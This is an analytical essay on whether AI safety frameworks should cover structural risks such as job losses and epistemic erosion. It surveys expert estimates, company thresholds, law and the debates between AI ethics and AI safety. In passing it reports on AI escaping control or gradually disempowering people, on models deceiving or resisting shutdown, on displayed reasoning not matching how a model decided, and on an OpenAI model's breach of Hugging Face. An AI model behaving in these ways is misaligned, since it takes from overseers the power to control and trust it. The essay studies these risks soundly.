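MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey that provides the best available figures on how worried experts are. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's. The 272 participants included university researchers, government policymakers, staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, and people who manage AI risk at banks and other large companies.

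Experts estimated how severe each of 24 risks could become between 2025 and 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more on average, assuming that organisations and governments added no new safeguards.

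They also considered a future with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective risk reduction. Five risks remained above 10%: inequality and unemployment, the centralisation of power, environmental harm, weapons and cyberattacks, and AI with dangerous capabilities. The first two are close to the gradual disempowerment scenario. "Loss of consensus reality", the category nearest to epistemic erosion, was not among the five, but its average, like that of every other risk, stayed above 5%.

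These numbers support concern about economic displacement, but not the claim that it threatens humanity's survival. The financial threshold is far below an existential catastrophe. If AI kept 3 million Americans out of work, as in the scenario Doug Elmendorf helped develop, and each lost $35,000 in a year, the total loss would exceed $100 billion. That would be terrible for the people affected, but the country could still respond. The category also covers inequality and worse working conditions, so an expert could rate it highly without expecting much unemployment.

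An average can also hide disagreement. If 90 experts put a risk at 5% and 10 put it at 60%, the average is 10.5%, about twice what nine in ten of them estimated. The participants came from a wide range of fields, and probably few were experts on all 24 risks. Many of the study's authors were also on the panel. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, though MIT states that the bank did not influence the data or their interpretation.

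The experts also did not assume that every AI system would be aligned, so the survey isn't a direct test of the hypothesis. "AI pursuing its own goals", the category closest to misalignment, was not among the five risks that stayed above 10%. But the five-year horizon and $100 billion threshold both favour harms already possible with present technology, so this result doesn't show that experts consider unemployment the greater danger in the long run. The worst outcomes of misalignment and gradual disempowerment would probably need more capable AI, and those of gradual disempowerment would probably also need more time.

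## Who acts on a risk once it is classed as structural?

Developers normally make their own staff responsible for testing models and building safeguards against risks they class as misuse or misalignment, but they usually expect someone else, such as a government or an industry body, to act on structural risks. Classing a risk as structural does not itself oblige anyone to act. This division of labour can be sensible only if the others know what they are supposed to do and have the means to do it.

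### Google DeepMind's reasons

Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their technical plan because each one often needs its own remedy, and that remedy is often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer can't easily provide. The ten-firm example supports this, since only a government could impose the tax that stopped the firms from harming one another. Many people would also object if a company decided alone how to handle structural risks, because those decisions are partly political.

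The exclusion applies only to a plan for technical research on severe harm. Shah and colleagues call technical solutions only half of the picture and governance the other half. They also leave out mistakes, because they think ordinary testing can make severe ones very unlikely. They describe structural risks as a much bigger category and do not treat them as minor.

They also expect alignment research to help governments hold models to "fuzzy specifications". Suppose a parliament requires AI assistants to give a fair account of both sides before a referendum. No engineer can write "fair" as an exact rule, but a developer with good alignment techniques could train a model towards it. Without those techniques, the law might be impossible to obey. Such regulation would help with some kinds of epistemic erosion, but less with economic displacement, where a government is more likely to regulate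 what employers do than how a model answers.

DeepMind's areas are supposed to group risks that similar measures would reduce, however, and structural risks often each need a different approach. The regional newspapers might need public money for reporters, while the accountancy firms might need a levy that pays for trainees. These cases are alike mainly in that a developer's usual tools don't work on them. A government that hears a risk is structural therefore learns that developers can't fix it, but not much about what would.

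### What the companies track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) all rely on thresholds, which are mostly levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with new laws. The table compares the four documents.

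| Risk | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two levels | Three tiers | One critical level and one lower level | Two thresholds |
| Cyberattacks | Two levels | Three tiers | One level | No separate threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Two levels | Part of loss of control | Two levels | One threshold |
| AI that escapes human control | Under study | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | One lower level | One threshold |
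| Manipulation | None | Named, but without tiers | One exploratory level | None |
| Job losses | None | None | None | None |
| Decline of public knowledge, apart from manipulation | None | None | None | None |

Google DeepMind's framework mentions structural risks only as something that could get worse if AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on societal impacts. A company may therefore still address a harm that has no threshold, but no test result obliges it to act.

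All three companies do have a threshold for automating one job, that of their own researchers. Google DeepMind's applies when AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Anthropic's applies if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The companies track this because faster AI progress could make every other danger arrive sooner, not because they are concerned about job losses. Still, these thresholds show that a developer can write one for replacing a type of worker. A threshold for accountants would be no harder to write, but deciding what should happen when a model crossed it would be much harder.

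OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five published criteria. There must be a plausible path to the harm and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

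Economic displacement could be severe enough, since keeping 3 million Americans out of work might cost more than $200 billion in two years. It more clearly fails the last criterion, that a harm be sudden or irreversible, because the losses build up gradually and governments can respond with benefits or training. A slow harm such as gradual disempowerment might meet that criterion by being irreversible, but this would be hard to show while there was still time to act.

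### One user or a whole economy

To set a threshold, a developer starts with a severe harm, works out how a model could contribute to it, and identifies the abilities the model would need. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons describes a model that could meaningfully help a novice to make a known threat. If OpenAI concludes that a model has reached that level, it must put safeguards in place before release. At the "Critical" level, it must also have them in place during development. Google DeepMind also sets an earlier alert threshold, which gives it time to prepare. The companies mostly judge for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold, and a review of the latest DeepMind version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

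Testing a model suits weapons risks because one dangerous user may be enough to cause harm. Economic displacement depends on how many employers adopt the model, which its test score doesn't measure. Suppose a country has 1 million clerks and a new model could do the work of 400,000 of them. About 20,000 could lose their jobs if firms employing 5% of the clerks adopt it, and about 320,000 if firms employing 80% do.

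Timing adds to the problem. A developer tests a model before release, but adoption might surge two years later because the price has fallen or competitors have switched, without any change in the model's abilities.

It is also unclear what safeguard a threshold for job losses should trigger. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for help with a dangerous virus, and few honest customers will notice, but a model that refused to settle insurance claims or draft letters would be useless to most of the people who pay for it.

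Some thresholds take into account how AI systems are used. One of Anthropic's applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to act independently and to deceive. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, and it can observe how its own staff use the models. To track a similar threshold for job losses, a developer would have to know what its rivals had sold, which tasks their customers had automated and whom those customers had stopped hiring. No single developer has enough of this information to tell when an economy has crossed such a threshold.

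### Manipulation, in and out

Developers have disagreed about whether manipulation belongs in a safety framework, and OpenAI has changed its position twice. In its first framework, a trial version from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. It said that persuasion risks did not meet its criteria and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI said it would deal with them through its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also supported technical standards and state laws on labelling where content comes from.

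OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal defended the narrower focus in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). She said the framework was for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole divided experts, with some praising its clearer categories and others raising concerns.

OpenAI didn't call persuasion structural, but its argument resembles Google DeepMind's. That argument has some merit, since a label showing that a photograph is genuine is of little use unless camera makers, publishers and social media companies all support it. But the change also had a drawback, because OpenAI measures tracked capabilities before it releases a major model, whereas an investigation of misuse usually begins after the misuse has happened.

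Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a harmful manipulation threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company said it had developed new tests involving human participants. In a later study, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned people to explicit steering by an AI system, less explicit steering or a comparison without AI, and measured their attitudes before and after. The study examined both whether the manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily a model attempts it (propensity).

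In the April 2026 version of its framework, DeepMind keeps the threshold but calls it exploratory. It recommends against very costly security for models that reach it, because it expects that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. Under OpenAI's criteria, the slowness of a harm can be a reason not to track the risk at all.

Manipulation then returned to OpenAI's documents because of the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it as a "systemic" risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It is the only risk in the document without tiers. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release is often a better remedy than testing beforehand. In announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework*, which still excluded persuasion, remained the foundation for handling its most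 serious risks.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* connects the decision with the cyber capabilities of a forthcoming model, Astra, and with an OpenAI model's breach of the AI company Hugging Face. The new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). An overhead that large gives some idea of how much computing a developer will use to control a risk it regards as its own.

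CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI also revised its Model Spec in October 2026, making human agency one of five core values and asking models to help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its models don't yet fully meet the new standard. If they come to meet it, the change could reduce sycophancy as well as deliberate manipulation.

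In less than three years, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk, stopped tracking it and brought it back in a document written for regulators. Experiments on persuasion improved during that time, but the kind of harm did not change. Even DeepMind's threshold covers only misuse. It would not be crossed by a dozen campaigns using AI to make truthful arguments, or by more accurate articles than anyone has time to check.

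### "Systemic" risk in law

The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, because the models reach many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products and services built on those models.

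Developers can use the Act's code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission (2025) describes the code's safety chapter as a set of practices for managing systemic risks, "i.e. risks from the most advanced models". A template for companies by the research organisation METR lists the four main risk categories as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

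The risks classed as systemic under EU law are largely model-level risks: a developer can trace them to one AI system or its user and reduce them with tests or safeguards on that system. For example, a terrorist who uses a model to design a weapon poses a systemic risk in the EU's sense and a misuse risk in DeepMind's. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks under EU law, whereas DeepMind's researchers leave the risks they call structural out of their plan.

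The phrase "society as a whole" is broad enough that a lawyer could argue that it covers mass unemployment. But the lawyer would also have to show that the risk came specifically from the models' high-impact capabilities, and employers can replace many clerks using models with fairly ordinary capabilities.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is harder to apply to structural risks. OpenAI's summary of the risks the Act covers includes a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. Economic displacement could easily cost more than that, but the losses would come from thousands of separate decisions over several years.

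These laws resemble the companies' own lists partly because lawmakers drew on the companies' work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the California law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A company may leave out a harm because it expects governments to deal with it, and lawmakers may then leave it out because they started from the company's list. The return of manipulation to OpenAI's documents shows that laws can also influence what companies include.

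### Labour law and economic research

Governments can act on these harms without an AI safety framework. Employment law already covers dismissals, and California's law of September 2026 extends it to firing decisions made by AI alone. Such a law could help a delivery driver whose app automatically dismisses him for a low rating. But it deals with how an employer reaches a decision, while economic displacement is mostly about whether the job still exists. The law wouldn't apply to a manager who personally decides to replace forty clerks with software, and it wouldn't help a graduate whom nobody hires.

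Developers contribute mainly by studying the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI both have economists who research AI's effects on work, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Claude. This research is useful because developers have information that governments lack. But the research is voluntary, and a company that finds worrying results doesn't have to change what it sells.

Supplying the missing data on each firm's AI use and hiring would probably be the easiest duty to assign. Developers have records of which firms buy their systems, and tax authorities have records of whom those firms employ. A statistical office with the legal power to combine these records could study displacement without publishing anything about a particular firm.

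### The "nobody's fault" objection

Critics can object that calling a harm "structural" suggests nobody is at fault, which is convenient for companies that profit from a foreseeable harm. A developer could sell software that replaces staff, publicly predict large job losses, and still describe those losses as society's problem. Because that description would be partly true, it would be a better excuse than denying the harm.

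The excuse is unsound because people and companies can contribute to a harm, or act wrongly, even if none of them could have prevented it alone.

Judging each developer only by the difference it makes alone can leave most of the harm unaccounted for. Suppose five developers have equal shares of a market, and their systems together eliminate 100,000 jobs. If one withdraws, its competitors win 95% of its customers, so only 1,000 jobs survive. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would prevent just 1% of the losses. Added together, these individual effects account for 5,000 jobs and leave out the other 95%, even though all 100,000 jobs would survive if the five withdrew together.

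Developers face the same problem with risks they accept as their own. Google DeepMind states that some of its safeguards will protect society only if all relevant companies provide similar ones. When deciding whether to release a model, it can consider whether competitors already offer equally capable models with few safeguards. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, although it promises to say so publicly and to remain more protective than the competitor.

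Anthropic has given the fullest explanation of why a developer may be unable to remove a risk alone. Its policy once committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It now argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it promises to promote but doesn't commit to following alone. Anthropic's approach shows that a company can keep a risk in its framework even if it can't remove that risk alone, so this inability isn't a sufficient reason to leave structural risks out. Some critics will still see Anthropic's reasoning as another convenient argument.

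### Duties without a single culprit

Governments have long assigned duties for harms with many causes. Suppose twenty factories each release 1 tonne of waste a year into a river that can absorb 12 tonnes, and the excess kills the fish. The fish would still die if one factory stopped, because the river would still receive 19 tonnes. A regulator can limit each factory to 0.6 tonnes without first deciding which factory killed the fish. In the United States, the government can sometimes even make one company pay to clean up land that several companies polluted.

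Financial regulation provides a closer comparison, because a bank can endanger others without breaking any rule. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed that the world's largest banks should hold extra capital to absorb losses. The amount depends on features such as a bank's size and its connections with other banks. The requirement applies even to a bank that has behaved well, because its failure would do more damage than a small bank's.

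A government could treat AI similarly. Large developers might have to report which occupations their customers automate, and large employers might pay a levy when they replace staff with AI, like the tax Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose. Neither duty would require proof that a particular company caused a particular worker's unemployment.

This reply refutes the claim that a structural harm is nobody's responsibility, but it is weaker evidence that governments will assign the responsibility well. An inspector can measure a factory's waste at the pipe, and nobody wants more of it in the river. But the sale that puts a clerk out of work also makes insurance cheaper, and economists still can't say how many jobs AI has eliminated. A levy based on poor estimates could discourage useful automation and miss the harmful kind. Epistemic erosion is even harder to regulate, because limiting the volume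 of accurate, lawful writing would restrict free speech.

Competition between countries weakens the comparison further. The twenty factories share one river and probably one government. If one country taxes automation, its firms may lose business to firms elsewhere, and its government may drop the tax for the same reason the newspaper editors gave up their reporters. Regulators did agree on common rules for large banks, which also operate across borders, but only after a crisis had put millions of people out of work.

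Until a government acts, a developer that calls a harm structural can fairly say that it can't solve the problem alone. But it can still share its data, publish its forecasts and support rules that would bind it and its competitors. Anthropic promises to promote industry-wide measures against weapons, misaligned systems and runaway AI research, but its list of recommendations has no entry for jobs.

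## Should AI safety frameworks cover these harms at all?

Anthropic's recommendations do not cover jobs, which could be an oversight or a sensible limit. Some researchers think a safety framework should deal only with the most severe harms and leave the rest to others. Some want economic displacement and epistemic erosion included because both could weaken the institutions that keep AI safe. Critics of the whole approach doubt that these harms belong in a framework built to prevent catastrophe, and would rather rely on ordinary law and policy.

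### The case for a high bar

Shah and colleagues limit their plan to severe harm, which they define as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They accept that other risks matter too, but a developer can handle most of those by watching what goes wrong and then deciding how to fix it. Waiting is too dangerous when the harm could be severe, so the developer has to prepare safeguards before there is clear evidence that AI can do the damage.

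Suppose one harm is certain to cost a country £10 billion a year, while another has a 1% chance each year of costing £1 trillion. Their expected cost is the same. But the government can measure the first harm, try a remedy and see whether it works, whereas it has to prevent the second before anyone has seen it happen. A framework can therefore cover only the second without implying that the first matters less.

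This argument works better for economic displacement than for epistemic erosion. Payroll records can show a fall in hiring within months, and a government can replace a training scheme that fails. Nobody keeps comparable records of how well a society reasons. Epistemic erosion also damages the reporting and public debate through which people would notice it, which makes waiting for evidence riskier.

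Shah and colleagues say their examples of structural risks "may or may not count as severe harm". Two of the examples are that AI companions could distract people from real relationships and that people could lose their sense of achievement as AI does more of their work. These outcomes would be sad but wouldn't endanger humanity. Another example is that AI systems could gradually take over political and economic responsibilities until people lose control, which would plainly count as severe harm. Severity is therefore a good reason to exclude some structural risks from safety frameworks, but a poor reason to exclude all of them.

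The word "incidents" may also exclude too much. Like the single-incident rule in California's law, it would leave out economic displacement. If the total damage were great enough, it's hard to see why it should have to come from one event.

### The institutions that AI safety depends on

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that safety frameworks should cover these harms. In their view, safe models are not enough without working institutions, because somebody has to decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it. If AI weakens regulators, courts and public debate, a country will also be less able to deal with misuse and misalignment.

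They give an example from before language models were widely used. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local election offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. A language model would make such requests much easier to write. Even if every request were lawful, a similar flood could leave an agency that supervises AI developers with fewer people to read the companies' safety reports.

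Investigations could also become harder if companies leave important decisions to AI models. A court can question an official under oath about why she refused someone a benefit. A model can also generate an explanation, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite growing evidence that the reasoning a model displays may not match how it reached its answer. Investigators may therefore be unable to reconstruct what happened, which would hamper an inquiry into a dangerous model as much as one into unfair dismissals.

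Another argument for inclusion is that these harms are easier to prevent than to reverse. It's cheaper to keep a newsroom open than to rebuild one after its reporters have found other work. But acting early means predicting which harms will occur, and some plausible predictions turn out to be wrong, as those about filter bubbles largely did.

These harms are only partly neglected. Economists study automation, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that political scientists have long studied the institutional problems they describe, but they find that this work lacks a place in AI safety. How much this gap matters depends on whether economists and political scientists can get the data they need from AI companies, and whether anyone with power acts on their findings.

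The argument about institutions also risks including too much. Corruption and civil war weaken a government's ability to regulate AI, but nobody would put them in an AI safety framework. It is sensible to include only harms that AI causes or makes much worse, though this limit will be hard to apply to something like the decline of local news, which began long before language models.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues partly answer the question of who would be responsible for these risks. They propose Institutional Safety Levels, which would work like a developer's capability thresholds but apply to public bodies. For example, if a court went from using AI to draft internal research memos to using it to recommend sentences or bail, it would automatically have to tell the people affected, keep full records of the system's reasoning, require a human to approve each decision and provide a way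 to appeal.

Letting a court set its own threshold avoids a problem with developers' thresholds, because the court knows how it uses AI and can change its own procedures. This approach would work much less well for insurance clerks who lose their jobs to software. No public body decides how many clerks the industry employs, so there is no obvious institution to set the threshold.

### Present injustice and future catastrophe

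Researchers in AI ethics, who study problems such as biased algorithms and unfair treatment of workers, have their own doubts about AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) report two in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. One is that people who fear losing control over AI assume the systems work well, when many of those in use do not. The other is that concern about future threats to humanity's existence obscures the harm AI already does.

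The second objection, applied to structural risk, would be that the category puts present injustices under a heading meant for future catastrophes. A delivery driver whose app dismisses him for a low rating is a good test of this objection. He knows which company is at fault, and he needs an appeal before his rent is due.

The counterfactual test would exclude his case, but people who compile lists of risks rarely apply it. They could easily treat his dismissal as one small example of a trend under a broad heading such as "inequality and employment quality", and a reader might conclude that no one could be held responsible.

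The objection also applies to how frameworks measure harm. Severity thresholds are based on how large the total damage could be, whereas much ethics research examines who suffers it. In the ADP payroll data, total employment grew while employment fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. A framework that counted only large national losses would have missed that decline.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that either field can mention the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing its own methods or priorities. That criticism could apply to a framework that lists structural risks but does nothing about them. It applies less to DeepMind's researchers than to most, because they say openly that they leave these risks out and explain why.

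### What the two fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how much AI ethics and AI safety have in common, using 3,555 papers collected up to July 2025. They took the 1,775 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences, both founded in 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they took the 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

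They listed risks for each field, with 60 detailed categories for ethics and 56 for safety. One researcher then read each paper's title and abstract and assigned up to three categories, first from the paper's own field and then from both lists combined. Nobody independently checked the labels, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

They highlight seven risks that both fields study:

- AI decisions that people can't explain
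- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- a lack of openness about training data
- conditions that differ from those in training
- malicious use

Ethics and safety researchers often focus on different questions, even about governance. Ethics researchers mainly see it as a way to establish who is liable, while safety researchers are more concerned with making systems technically reliable.

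Most ethics and safety papers hardly discuss the other field, but their categories overlap modestly. In this group, 17% of the ethics papers' categories came from the safety list, and 28% of the safety papers' categories came from the ethics list.

Economic displacement and epistemic erosion, the two standard examples of structural risk, fall largely within AI ethics. Ethics papers give much more attention than safety papers do to AI's current and near-term effects on working conditions, and AI-driven polarisation is classed as an ethics topic. But sycophancy, the part of epistemic erosion that developers can most easily treat as misalignment, is classed as a safety topic. A safety framework that covered both harms in full would take on subjects in which the ethics field has more experience.

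Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study places 95.4% of papers under "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring can't detect a refusal. An OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, rated how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined ideas from both, and the study classed papers with low ratings on both measures as disengaged. A paper about hidden backdoors in software would score low simply because it had no reason to mention racial bias, so the figure probably shows specialisation more than hostility.

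The ratings are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate for engagement and lower for integration. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own ratings, so the final figure is not a fully independent check.

Only 32 papers rejected the other field's framing of problems, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so. Another 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems, and 72 placed them side by side with little discussion of how they fit together.

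A second OpenAI model sorted the content of these 163 papers into 15 themes. The rarest, found in six papers, was that AI systems that are safe individually may not be safe together, which is close to the central idea of structural risk. The count covers only papers that engage with the other field, so it doesn't show how rare the idea is in either field. Between 14% and 16% of the papers in each group discussed how competition makes safety a collective problem. They largely agreed that competition undermines precautions, but differed over whether developers and states could make credible agreements to prevent this.

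### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the catastrophe framing for different reasons. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

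They think AI's effects on the economy will take decades because companies first have to build products with better models, then people have to adopt those products, and finally organisations have to change how they work. Electricity followed this pattern. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the productivity benefits were hard to find. They came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

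Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. These figures are out of date because people use it more now, but the number of people who have tried a chatbot is still a poor measure of how much they use it for work.

If AI is normal in this sense, its harms will probably resemble those that earlier technologies caused in capitalist societies, such as inequality. Societies already have ways to deal with these harms, including employment law, taxes and benefits. Narayanan's slides based on the same work, *AI as Normal Technology*, summarize the advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion".

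Resilience is the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of the essay *AI as Normal Technology* lists four groups of measures to build it. The first protects democratic institutions and civil society, a goal similar to that of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. The others build technical and policy skills for defence, help however AI develops, or are meant for a future in which AI remains under human control. So someone can reject the catastrophe framing and still want to prevent epistemic erosion.

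### Would ordinary policy be enough?

Kapoor and Narayanan defended their view against the journalist Derek Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up. Thompson agrees that AI's effects on jobs have been slow, but thinks its other dangers justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing certain models.

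They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Their main examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons. They doubt that restrictions on models would work for long, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. They prefer to strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids.

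Many remedies for structural harms would count as ordinary by this standard. If a parliament responded to job losses by taxing firms that replaced staff with AI, the tax would address a demonstrated harm, fall on the firms that caused it and go through normal lawmaking. Requiring developers to report which occupations their customers automate would place only a light burden on companies that are less directly responsible.

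A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship, reads Narayanan and Kapoor similarly, and thinks their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as misinformation and labour displacement. Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with people who want these harms in safety frameworks may therefore be mainly about where the subject belongs, and much less about what governments should do.

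Taiwan's experience supports both sides. In 2024, fake advertisements that used AI to impersonate public figures spread on social media in Taiwan. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 447 randomly chosen citizens discussed the problem in 44 online groups, and their proposals led to a law that made platforms liable for such advertisements. The law passed with support from several parties, and the advertisements fell by 94% within a year. But this was an unusually clear case of misuse, and the platforms could remove the harmful content. A similar law could do little about the sheer volume of accurate articles.

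Kapoor and Narayanan admit that ordinary policymaking often works badly. Resilience needs many public bodies to cooperate, and they think the US federal government has become bad at this because too many people can block or delay a decision. They see this as a reason to repair the normal process. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are less hopeful, because they think AI may weaken the process while people are trying to repair it. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI could concentrate wealth in ways that erode a society's political ability to correct itself. They also suspect institutions may have years to adjust to AI, rather than the decades they had with earlier technologies.

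*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a Substack post by oliviahelens, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to infer from gradual effects that AI is like earlier technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. She concedes that they are probably "closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Her criticism is fair, because a harm that arrives slowly can still be severe, as gradual disempowerment would be if it happened. She also allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, so people can agree on what to do without first settling whether AI is "normal".

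### Unlike risks in one framework

A biologist who can test whether a model would help someone make a dangerous virus has no special knowledge of how many clerks will lose their jobs. A company can get that knowledge by hiring economists, but hiring them would not give the company the authority to set employment policy.

An expert assessment only has to describe the evidence, so it doesn't need the authority to act on the risks it covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* can cover biological weapons in one chapter and jobs in another without anyone having to run a programme for both. The limits on what a developer can measure or control alone may justify leaving structural risks out of its thresholds, but they are no reason to omit those risks from an expert assessment or from the part of the developer's framework that says what it will share with governments.

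A government falls between the two. It has authority over both employment and dangerous technology, but usually assigns them to different ministries. A single AI agency might notice connections that separate ministries would miss, such as when a company's layoffs include the staff who supervise its AI systems, but it might also be mediocre at every part of its job. If separate ministries acted on a shared assessment, the government would keep most of the benefit of a broad view without needing one body to master every subject.

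### Does attention to one risk take it from another?

Some ethics researchers think talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming, and a safety researcher could equally fear that a debate about jobs will crowd out work on misalignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe AI ethics and AI safety as competing for scarce attention, public awareness and funding, but they did not test whether one field loses when the other gains. They studied the content of papers and did not examine funding, which they suspect may be a main cause of the hostility that does exist.

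The specialisation found among researchers gives some reason to doubt that individuals would switch topics. Someone who has spent years on software backdoors is unlikely to start studying local newspapers because a framework now covers epistemic erosion, but money and officials' time are easier to redirect.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say the two agendas are "not competing priorities", because aligned models need good institutions, which increasingly need technical tools. Even if that is true, a funder may still have to choose between them. A foundation with £10 million that spends £3 million on the effects of AI on local news has £7 million left for alignment. But if the wider subject attracts a second foundation that would never have funded alignment research, that foundation's spending takes no money away from alignment.

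Finding out whether broader frameworks cause distraction therefore requires data on budgets and staff time, not the content of papers. A useful study would compare funders or government agencies that added structural risks to their work with similar ones that didn't, and track how much each spent on misuse and misalignment before and after the change. It would also have to separate new spending from relabelled existing spending, since an agency could report a large increase in "AI safety" spending without hiring anyone.
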